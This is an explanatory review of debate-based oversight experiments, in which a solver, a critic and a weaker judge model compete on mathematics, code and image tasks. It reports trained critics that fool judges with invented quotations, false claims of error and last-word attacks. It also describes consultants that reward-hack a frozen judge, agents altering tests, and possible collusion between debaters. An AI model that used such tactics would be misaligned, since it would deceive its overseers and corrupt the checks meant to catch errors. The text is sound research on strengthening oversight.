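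The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge in preliminary runs. It had also added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests, where untrained critics rarely objected to correct solutions. Here, with the weakened judge, the trained critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that Alice had misread the problem. A rebuttal helps against such bluffs because Alice can point out what the solution actually says.

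In the rebuttals, Alice answered Bob's bold type and capitals with her own and accused him of misconduct, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did after the critique alone. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, though they say the behaviour in the later turns was not what they had hoped for.

The weakened judge with the rebuttal had a lower MCC than the normal judge without it, but its MCC declined at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that accuracy may depend more on how fast a judge deteriorates than on how good it is initially. A mediocre judge that doesn't get worse still gives right answers an advantage, although the policy learns more slowly from it.

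### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, the prompt told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. She did so clumsily at first, sometimes revealing the instruction by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. During training, she learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy rose to about the same peak as under the ordinary prompt. This happened with and without Bob, but with debate her accuracy again peaked higher and the judge stayed more reliable.

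With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts, although the judge made more mistakes. Training did not stop Bob from inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed.

The researchers think Alice dropped her instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This is encouraging, but they call it a fairly mild test. A prompt is easy to override, and Alice was rewarded for disobeying it from the first step. A model that had learned a dishonest goal in earlier training might keep it, or might avoid trying the answers that training would reinforce, as Buhl and colleagues fear.

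### Alternatives that didn't work

Kenton and colleagues also tried defences that use less compute. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would protect the judge from a persuasive wrong one. Instead, Alice hacked the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. This method also rewards one solution in every pair, even when both are wrong.

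In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked below the baseline's and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics. This matters for information-flow control because it shows that a rule meant to make an answer easier to judge can make the answer worse.

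Two variants of debate also did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs. One allowed draws, and the other used a finished model as the critic without training it further. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. That would make sense if a fixed critic, like a fixed judge, has weaknesses that Alice can learn to exploit, but they give few details of these runs.

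### A critic rewarded for the truth

Bob stopped improving fairly early in the main runs. To test whether this was the limit of Bob's ability, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob in two ways, both using the answer key. In the first, Bob was rewarded for correctly classifying Alice's solution as right or wrong, and learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the second, Bob was rewarded only if the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading Bob's critique, and improved slowly.

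So the policy can learn to recognise many wrong solutions but has trouble persuading the judge. The judge may be too inconsistent for Bob to learn what works, or it may change its verdict too rarely. Either problem would limit what debate can achieve with this judge, because finding a flaw helps only if the judge accepts it. The second task was also harder than Bob's usual one, since Bob had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

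### Whether Bob has to be honest

In their post, Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's bluffs mostly don't matter, even though the method is meant to promote honesty, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob's job is to put that answer under as much pressure as possible, and they compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. He may lie, provided that Alice's best response is still to give a correct answer and explain it well.

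They also see some benefit in Bob's natural advantage. Because he reads Alice's solution before he attacks it, she has to write one that will withstand whatever criticism he chooses. On this view, a biased critic makes the training stricter, which is safer than making it lax.

The argument holds only if Bob's lies fail often enough. If they work equally well against right and wrong solutions, Alice gains nothing by being right, as happened when Bob had no word limit. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and list Bob's "silly, surface level attempts" to sway the judge as perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work. They also worry that the limits needed to restrain Bob could hide real flaws in Alice's solutions.

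If Alice and Bob share weights, developers can discard Bob's text, but they still deploy the network that learned to bluff as Bob. The post's main argument for debate is that bad habits rewarded in training can spread. For example, a coding agent that gets away with altering its tests may come to act as though the ends justify the means in general. Rewarding Bob for making things up might have a similar effect. Alice's score in mathematics wouldn't reveal it, and the researchers leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work. Separate networks would reduce this risk but double the memory needed for training.

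### Beyond checkable mathematics

Developers need debate for tasks where no program can check the result, such as open-ended research or summaries of long documents, rather than for problems with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that on these tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds good. A critic can always find something to dislike in an essay, even when it has no clear error of the kind found in algebra.

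Mathematics may have made debate harder in one respect, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer alone. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so when Bob exposed such a step, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself to decide who had won. The 2018 proposal avoided this by letting a single refuted claim decide the debate. Finding a faulty step could be more useful on tasks where the reasoning counts as well as the result.

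The policy was also only modestly more capable than the judge, and both belong to the same family of models. People overseeing a far more capable system might fail in other ways. The researchers think the experiment more closely resembles a setup in which each generation of models judges the next, while people design the rules and audit the results. For tasks with no answer key, they suggest training with small models and using the verdicts of a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of correct answers. That judge would have its own weaknesses, but the policy would have had no chance to learn to exploit them.

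Finally, debate requires both players to compete. Two copies of an already misaligned model could instead cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose starting debate training while a model is still well behaved enough not to collude. In a concurrent project with smaller models, training raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to mislead the judge even without collusion.

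## Training runs in which the critic learned to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a July 2026 update from Wells, Velja and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. In the Wells experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make the judge reject correct answers.

### A better solver and a worse judge

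One open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both solver and critic. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model. In a second set of runs, the judge was a fixed copy of the Qwen model. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Wells and colleagues compared four sources of reward:

- consultancy, with no critic
- a two-turn debate, with a solution and a critique
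- a four-turn debate, which adds a rebuttal from the solver and a final statement from the critic
- ground truth, with no judge

With the Llama judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs. It was highest in the ground-truth run, lowest in the consultancy run, and in between in the two debate runs. With the Qwen judge, accuracy was similar across runs. That judge's verdicts were almost perfect at the start of training, so a critic could do little to improve them.

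Each curve comes from a single random seed, so luck could explain some of the differences. Wells and colleagues also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They treat the results as an illustration and make no claim about which method is better.

The judge became less accurate during training even though the solver's accuracy kept rising. In the four-turn debate with Llama, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also became less accurate, but later and by a smaller amount.

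The transcripts show that the critic learned to mislead the judge by condemning every solution in harsh, emotive language and repeatedly insisting that the work was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn debate, it also learned to agree with the solution at first, which left the solver nothing to rebut, and then to attack it in the final statement.

### Why false charges pay

The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is wrong. If the solution is correct, the critic can invent a flaw and win whenever the judge believes it, whereas admitting that the solution is correct wins only if the judge makes a mistake unprompted. The rules don't penalize the critic for inventing a flaw that the judge doesn't believe. The prompts told the debaters to seek the truth, but this had no more lasting effect than Kenton and colleagues' "Honest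 Broker" prompt.

An honest critic also wins fewer debates as the solver improves. With a perfect judge, a critic that points out real errors can win 40% of debates against a solver that is right 60% of the time, but only 10% against one that is right 90% of the time. The critic then has more to gain from false charges, because more of the solutions are correct.

A critic that speaks last takes even less risk in making a false accusation, because nobody can respond to it. The judge has to check the accusation alone, and the judge is the weakest model in the debate.

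### How a solver can learn while losing most debates

Training doesn't need the solver to win often. It needs right solutions to win more often than wrong ones. These invented figures assume that 80% of solutions are right:

| Situation | Right solution wins | Wrong solution wins | Gain from being right | Correct verdicts | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic is mostly honest | 85% | 35% | 50 points | 81% | 0.25 |
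| Critic condemns everything | 25% | 5% | 20 points | 39% | 0.79 |
| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 20% | 1.00 |
| No critic, solver fools the judge | 97% | 92% | 5 points | 79% | none |

In the second row, the judge rejects three quarters of the correct solutions, but a correct solution is still five times as likely to win as a wrong one. Wells and colleagues' training software compared each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same problem. Here that average is 0.21, so a correct solution scores 0.04 above it on average and a wrong one 0.16 below. The solver therefore still learns to produce correct solutions, even though it loses most of its debates.

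The last row has twice as many correct verdicts as the second, but its verdicts push the solver towards right answers only a quarter as strongly. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its verdicts are for training the solver. This may be why debate beat consultancy in an experiment where debate made the judge much less accurate.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general rule for yes-or-no rewards. Let J, the quantity in the gain column, be 1 minus the share of right answers rejected minus the share of wrong answers approved. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and learns to give wrong answers if J is negative. Some training algorithms divide by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, so the push becomes J/σ. This makes the second row's push about twice the last row's instead of four times.

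Experiments with random errors fit the rule. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted the verdicts on programs at chosen rates and recorded the best score each run reached on unit tests. The score was 0.892 when 5% of correct programs were rejected and 5% of wrong ones were approved. Raising only the rejection rate to 50% gave 0.896. With both rates at 50%, which made the verdicts unrelated to correctness, the score fell to 0.781. These runs used one seed, so only the larger differences mean much.

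A critic's false charges aren't random, however. If short solutions are the easiest to condemn as incomplete, the solver will learn to write long ones, and a measure of final answers won't show the change. Nothing in the game keeps the critic at the second row, either. Its reward keeps rising until it wins every debate, and well before that the solver stops learning from many batches. If the judge approves 2% of solutions, a batch of eight attempts at one problem will contain no approved solution 85% of the time, and the solver can't learn from such a batch which attempt was best.

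### Two proposed repairs

Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the solver can show that a criticism is false. Suppose a false criticism raises the chance of rejection by 60 points, which adds 0.60 to the critic's expected reward. If the rules catch half of all false criticisms, the penalty has to exceed 1.2 to outweigh that gain. If the rules also penalise a quarter of sound criticisms by mistake, a penalty of 1.2 lowers an honest critic's expected reward by 0.30 per criticism, and the critic may stop mentioning flaws that are hard to explain.

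It is hard to decide which criticisms are false. The solver would gain by calling them all false, so someone else has to decide, and the judge isn't a safe choice because the critic has already fooled it.

An outside check on the critic's claims solves this problem where one exists. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to name one specific flaw in a solver's text or program, such as a wrong date or an input that the code mishandles. A separate validator checks whether the flaw is real. The critic wins if it is, and otherwise the solver wins.

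On short biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, the method reached a factual precision of 0.889, against 0.867 for a method that checked every claim and 0.723 for one that relied on a reward model. It used about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for the exhaustive method. The test set had only 50 people, so the saving in checks is more convincing than the gain in precision. Wu and colleagues could check claims against Wikipedia and run programs on test inputs, but there is no such validator for a complaint that an essay is shallow.

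Indirect evidence suggests that penalties can discourage fabrication without making a model unpersuasive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained a small model to act as a prosecutor and choose what evidence to show a judge. Ordinary training made it fabricate and misrepresent more. Penalising such strategies suppressed many of them, and the model could still move the judge towards conviction. A prosecutor isn't quite a critic, though, and in debate the penalties would have to keep working as training pushed the critic to get around them.

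The other fix is to have both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can answer the other's. The critic would no longer get the last reply, but it could still pretend to agree and save its objection for the closing statement, when the solver can't respond. Some competitive debate formats forbid new arguments in closing speeches, but a judge model would need to enforce that ban. Another option, from Barnes and Christiano's earlier rules, is to let a debater give up some reward in exchange for an extra round.

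In an earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters spoke simultaneously during training, and judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. But those debaters defended opposite answers to a reading question, so neither gained simply from having an answer rejected. Wells and colleagues had not tested either fix when they published, and they don't know whether such fixes would make debate robust or only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

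### Best-of-N as a substitute for training

Training runs are slow to repeat, and a poor result may reflect the training algorithm's settings rather than the debate's rules. In 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment therefore imitated training without changing any model's weights. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Raising N increases the pressure to please the judge, much as longer training does.

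They drew answers from a pool of 50. If k is an answer's rank, counted from the lowest score, best-of-N selects it with probability

(k/50)ᴺ − ((k − 1)/50)ᴺ

At N = 1, every answer has a 2% chance of winning. At N = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance, and one of the top ten wins 89% of the time.

With a critic, the selection happens in two stages. For each solution, the critic writes several critiques and favours those that leave the solution with the lowest score. The solver then favours the solutions that score best after this treatment. An invented example shows why a critic might help even if nobody selects its critiques:

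| Solution | Score without a critic | Scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the solver picks the wrong solution. Averaging three ordinary critiques is enough to reverse that choice. Using the harshest critique instead widens the gap but doesn't change which solution wins.

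In the experiment, the solver and critic were Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its private reasoning switched off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered in one word. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and proofs in the language Lean, and were chosen because Sonnet solved them at most 60% of the time. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

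Adding a critic raised accuracy above that of the judge alone, and on programming and Lean it countered exploitation of the judge. Selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference. A follow-up analysis in the post's comments found that averaging over a larger number of ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one helped only on programming with a rebuttal.

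Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and the puzzles but reduced it on Lean, where giving the solver more thinking tokens worked better than debate. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals on code and puzzles, but their critics were free to agree with a solution. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade the critic to concede, so rebuttals had more bad objections to correct. That prompt may also explain why selection added so little, since the critic was already attacking everything before selection began.

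In one programming example, selection rewarded a critique that rested on a false calculation. The solver had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tried the case of two points joined to a centre, miscalculated the answer as 6, and acknowledged that the formula also gave 6. The judge put the solver's chance of being right at 59%. In the strongest critique, the critic tried the same case, put the answer at 4, and called the formula wrong. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5, so the formula is wrong and the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on a false calculation that it evidently hadn't checked.

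Arcadia Alignment doesn't regard the null result on critics as conclusive, since the method is too noisy to detect small gains and the solver may not have been under enough pressure to need a better critic. Best-of-N also treats every question separately, so it can select a harsh critique that the model would have written anyway, but it can't teach the critic to be harsh everywhere, as Wells and colleagues' critic learned to be. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a critic should train over a long run. Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and Wu and colleagues also got better results with critics that kept learning.

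### Why the two training experiments came out differently

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, hardest two levels | similar to a harder competition |
| Private reasoning | at most 768 tokens | no such cap |
| Critique | at most 768 tokens | at most 50 to 150 words |
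| Debate runs per judge and protocol | one | four in the main comparison |

Kenton and colleagues favour saturation as the explanation. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most MATH problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by capping its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own policy had more left to learn as solver and critic. The payoffs partly support this explanation, because a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report. But Kenton and colleagues' critic also came to face mostly correct solutions, and their judge stayed much more reliable.

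The length limits may matter more. Wells and colleagues' cap of 768 tokens is roughly 575 words of English, nearly four times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed, and Kenton and colleagues' critic also came to dominate the game when it had no limit. The 768-token cap also restricted the private reasoning a critic needs to find a real error, while leaving plenty of room for rhetoric. Kenton and colleagues kept critiques short but gave the critic room to reason privately. Their judge could also reason at length, and when they removed that ability, their critic turned to bluffing. Repeating the Qwen runs with short critiques and longer private reasoning would help separate these explanations from saturation.

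## Image experiments in which debaters choose what the judge sees

When language models train by debate, a good or bad result may come from the rules of the debate, the training algorithm or habits the models already had. Experiments with small images avoid much of this confusion. The debaters only choose which parts of an image the judge sees, so a computer can search for their best moves without training them.

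### The 2018 experiment with digits

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, picked at random, and then used it, without further training, as the judge. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one. The debaters took turns revealing one pixel each, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, but the one defending the false digit could choose pixels that made that digit seem more likely.

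| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins | Honest debater wins if the liar needn't name a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The liar could try all nine false digits on each image, and the honest debater won only if it beat all of them. Making the liar name a digit helped so much because the honest debater could then choose pixels to counter that digit.

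Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A dark pixel where an 8 would be bright proves that the digit isn't an 8, but the honest debater couldn't reveal one because the rules allowed only bright pixels.

The experiment had no consultancy baseline, so it couldn't show whether the opponent helped. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* later added one and reported accuracies on MNIST of about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy. A follow-up showed that this comparison also lacked an important baseline.

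### The 2026 version

The follow-up, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, appeared in August 2026. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them, which allows 58,905 views of one image. Alice sees the whole image, claims that it belongs to a particular one of ten classes, and tries to make the judge agree. In consultancy she picks all four cells. In debate she picks two and Bob, who also sees the whole image, picks the other two. Either one debater picks both cells before the other picks, or they alternate one cell at a time.

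Both debaters play minimax, meaning each picks the move with the best result if the opponent replies as well as possible. Alice also chooses her claim this way, so she names the true class only if that gives her the best result.

The researchers used three image datasets: MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They also made a "whitened" version of each, which removes differences between the classes in average brightness and in how pixels vary together. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels can do no better than chance on the whitened versions.

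The experiments measure both selection accuracy and judge accuracy. Selection accuracy is how often Alice's claim is right, and judge accuracy is how often the judge favours the right class, given what it has seen. Selection accuracy matters more if developers keep only Alice's answer after training, as Kenton and colleagues propose.

The researchers also compared three scoring rules. Suppose that an image shows a 4, Alice claims 4, and the most plausible alternative is 9. Alice's score depends on the probabilities that the judge assigns once it has seen all four cells:

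| Rule | Bob's claim | Judge gives 4 a 0.6 and 9 a 0.3 | Judge gives 4 a 0.4 and 9 a 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | none | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Symmetric | 9, named early | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Symmetric | 4, named early | 0 | 0 |
| Bob claims last | the judge's favourite | 0 | −0.1 |

Under the asymmetric rule, Bob only criticises, and Alice scores the probability the judge gives her claim. Under the symmetric rule, Bob must also name a class, and Alice scores the judge's probability for her class minus the probability for Bob's. This makes criticism riskier for Bob, but if he expects every rival class to lose, he does best by naming the same class as Alice. The difference is then zero whichever cells they reveal, so neither has a reason to show the judge something useful. The researchers therefore propose letting Bob name his class only after all the cells are visible. He must still commit to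 an answer, but he now has a reason to look for cells that favour a rival class.

### Quantilizers as a dial

Training strength is hard to vary cleanly in a language model. The image experiment varies it with quantilizers, a kind of agent that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it follows the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

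A quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Suppose that 1% of the views of an image mislead the judge. A consultant who picks at random from the best-scoring 10% of views shows a misleading one at most 10% of the time, but one who picks from the best-scoring 1% might show a misleading view every time.

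*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this guarantee can fail if actions can also have large unmeasured benefits. A trusted distribution may then look harmless on average only because a few very good actions offset some very bad ones, which a quantilizer may keep. In Carey's three simulated control tasks, quantilizers beat agents that maximised a faulty reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one.

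In the image experiment, the trusted distribution is a uniformly random choice of cells. A quantilized consultant ranks all 58,905 views separately for each class, by how strongly they make the judge believe in that class. She then claims the class with the highest average over its top k views. Suppose that an image of a 4 had only six views:

| Class | Judge's probabilities on the six views, from highest to lowest | Top 1 | Average of top 2 | Average of all |
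|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The strongest consultant claims 9 because of a single highly unusual view, while a slightly weaker one claims 4. When k is at its maximum, the consultant has no influence over the evidence, and her claim is the judge's average opinion over every possible view.

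### Results with a frozen judge

The researchers first trained the judge on random views and froze it, as in 2018. They used the asymmetric rule and searched every possible play on 10,000 test images per dataset. These are the accuracies of the judge on one random view, of its average over all views, and of the claims that the strongest agents made. The debate column is for alternating turns:

| Images | One random view | Average over all views | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
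|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant grew stronger, selection accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. This is a very pure case of reward hacking, because Alice can see the whole image and could always have named the right class. Under debate, accuracy stayed nearly flat, though it ended 4 points lower on the whitened photographs.

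Debate does much better than the strongest consultant but adds very little to the judge's own average. With Alice and Bob equally strong, and at whatever strength suited debate best, it beat that average by only 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 on ordinary digits and less than 1 on the other four datasets. The gap between 95% and 90% in the earlier experiment is therefore mostly due to the damage the strong consultant did.

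Better play could have made the judge much more accurate. For every image, the researchers looked for the four-cell view that most favoured the answer of a classifier that sees the whole image. With these views, the judge was right 96.8% of the time on the whitened clothing. On the photographs it was right 70.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the classifier itself (70.9%). This suggests that when the classifier was wrong, the judge usually gave the same wrong answer, so four well-chosen cells can apparently lead this judge to wrong answers as well as right ones.

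The judge's own accuracy, by contrast, rose on five of the six datasets as the consultant grew stronger, because the consultant chose clearer evidence. It fell only when the consultant was near full strength. In debate, a stronger Bob made Alice's claims slightly more accurate on most datasets but made the judge less accurate. Similarly, in Wells and colleagues' training runs, the solver improved while the judge got worse.

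### Results with trained judges

A judge that has seen only random views doesn't expect anyone to choose the evidence. In the second half of the study, the researchers trained judges on the views that the agents actually selected. At each step Alice and Bob played against the current judge, and the researchers then adjusted the judge towards the true class. They also varied whether the judge could see Alice's claim. These are the results on ordinary digits, with two turns in the debates:

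| Protocol | Claim hidden: selection | Claim hidden: judge | Claim visible: selection | Claim visible: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 95.8% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Debate, asymmetric | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| Debate, symmetric | 93.8% | 58.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Debate, Bob claims last | 88.1% | 87.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Debate no longer had an advantage, since consultancy and two-turn debate were within about a point of each other on both digits and whitened clothing when the judge could see the claim. Under the symmetric rule, when the judge couldn't see the claims, its accuracy fell to about the level of random views. As the earlier example suggests, this happened because Alice and Bob often agreed and had no reason to reveal anything informative.

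When the judge could see Alice's claim, it learned to accept the claim nearly every time. But training penalised the judge for accepting false claims, so it also learned to be somewhat less confident when the visible cells didn't fit the claim. This was enough that Alice didn't benefit from most false claims.

The researchers also trained judges that saw the same cells without knowing which player had revealed each one. When the claim was hidden and the asymmetric rule applied, knowing who revealed each cell raised judge accuracy from 87.0% to 92.3% in two-turn debates. When the claim was visible, knowing this made almost no difference, so the judge was hardly using the fact that one player opposed the other.

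The trained consultant tried only 1,296 random views per image instead of all 58,905. This complicates the comparison with the frozen judge, because a weaker search has fewer chances to find a misleading view. But in a further experiment on whitened clothing, a consultant that searched 1,296 views reached 76.6%, compared with 73.6% for one that searched 324, whereas more search did harm against a frozen judge. Training the judge therefore seems to have removed much of its vulnerability to misleading views.

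Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates with nearly all the trained judges, and the researchers have no clear explanation. This may be because each player sampled only six cells to consider per turn. When the agents searched every play against a frozen judge, two-turn and four-turn debates did about equally well.

Training failed when the researchers asked the judge only whether Alice's claim was right, the same question Kenton and colleagues ask their frozen judge. Selection accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of chance, for ten of the thirteen judges, even though the judges' errors kept shrinking in training. Once claims are no better than random guesses among ten classes, a judge can be right 90% of the time by rejecting all of them. The researchers advise training a judge to give a probability for every possible answer, but they don't know how to do this for open-ended questions.

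### Whether the opponent is only a regulariser

The researchers conclude that Bob acts mostly as a regulariser, something that limits how far an agent can push a score. They think he helps by keeping Alice away from the rare views that fool the judge, rather than by letting the judge settle questions that would otherwise be too hard for it, which is the benefit described in the 2018 complexity argument.

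Their two main results both fit this reading. Debate did not clearly beat the judge's average, and it lost its advantage when the judge learned to expect chosen evidence. It should have done better on both counts if the exchange between Alice and Bob gave the judge much new insight. Arcadia Alignment's results with language models also fit, since averaging many ordinary critiques helped more consistently than selecting the most damaging one.

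A regulariser can still be valuable, but a quantilized consultant avoids reward hacking only if somebody sets the strength of the quantilization correctly. *MONA* (2025) points out that the right strength is hard to judge when the overseer can't detect the hacking. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that making a quantilizer optimise harder may seem to improve its performance while the risk grows, until it suddenly fails. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a similar softening of the selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error. In the image experiment, debate gave nearly its best accuracy with both players at full strength, so nobody had to tune how strongly they optimised.

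The evidence against the complexity argument is much weaker, because that argument concerns a judge who lacks computing power. The judge in the image experiment mainly lacks evidence, and the debaters make no intermediate claims for it to check. Irving and colleagues also describe an informal game between people that is closer to the original idea. Two debaters argue in words about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. If Alice says that a spot is a cat's green eye, Bob has to offer another explanation that fits everything around it, and the dispute narrows until one pixel can settle it. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game but did not test it formally.

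In the 2026 study, researchers added a minimal form of argument by letting the players attach a one-bit signal to each cell. The players mostly used it to repeat Alice's claim, which the judge could already see, and accuracy barely changed. One bit per cell is far too little to express an argument about a cat's eye, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from language.

### Where images could mislead

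The regulariser reading depends on random pieces of these images usually pointing to the right class. Four random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot, and averaging over many such samples wouldn't help much. In Michael and colleagues' hidden-story experiments, debaters supplied passages that the judge needed and that a dishonest consultant had left out. An opponent can therefore add information that averaging over random evidence would not.

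Averaging also does not remove a judge's systematic errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

Debate has trouble with questions that a few pieces of evidence do little to settle. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a game modelled on the 2018 experiment, in which debaters reveal true facts to a judge who ignores the fact that the debaters chose them. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, each has an even chance of being on, and all of them are. If Alice can reveal only two, and Bob spends his turns on irrelevant facts, the judge still puts the chance that all ten are on at 1 in 256. Bob can also stall by revealing an apparent problem that Alice must use a turn to explain.

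Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the right answer. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The 2018 figures fit this, since with six pixels, going second gained the honest debater 3 points when the liar had to name a digit, and 14 points in the less accurate version without that rule.

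Bob also has fewer ways to cheat in an image game than in a debate in words. He can pick unhelpful cells but can't invent cells, whereas the critics that Wells and colleagues trained won by calling correct solutions wrong.

Training the judge is also much easier with images, because every image has a label. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would require knowing the answers that the debate is supposed to reveal. For tasks without known answers, developers could only train a judge on other tasks that have them, and hope that its caution carries over. The results with a fixed judge may therefore be the better guide to tasks without known answers, and in those results an opponent helped.

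Finally, when the agent and the judge both want the right answer, an opponent can stop them from relying on a code, which is a different role from regularising. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes pictures of boats and islands that all contain both sea and sky. A helper who knows the class could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and the judge would learn this code without seeing a boat or an island. An adversary breaks the code by showing the sky from a boat picture. The consultant in the image experiment has no use for such a code, because she gains from any class the judge believes.

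Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census data, with a classifier they had trained to accept only men. When they penalised the helper for revealing a person's sex, it signalled the sex through education and working hours instead. Once they also trained the classifier to resist an adversary, the helper went back to revealing the sex openly. Under a heavier penalty it hid the sex again, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

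## When hiding information from a judge helps and when it hurts

Kenton and colleagues made debate training work by limiting critiques to 150 words, which gave the judge less to read. But Michael and colleagues' judges did worse when a dishonest consultant withheld passages of the story from them. Limiting what a judge sees can therefore help or harm, and developers need a way to predict which.

### Why more information should never hurt

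Suppose a judge can have either a full report or a garbled version, made by someone who deleted parts or added noise without knowing the truth. The judge can always do at least as well with the full report, because the judge could garble it in the same way and then decide as they would have from the garbled version. David Blackwell proved the converse in the early 1950s. If one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second is a garbled version of the first.

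The argument assumes that the evidence stays the same however the judge uses it, and that the judge draws the right conclusions from it. A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on how the judge uses it, but training changes a policy's answers to suit the judge. As for the second assumption, suppose a judge gets 80% of verdicts right by checking the working, and a solution's tone reveals nothing about whether it is correct. If tone makes the judge reverse one verdict in ten, regardless of whether that verdict was right, accuracy falls to 74%. A judge who can't ignore the tone, as an ideal judge would, is therefore more accurate when it is hidden.

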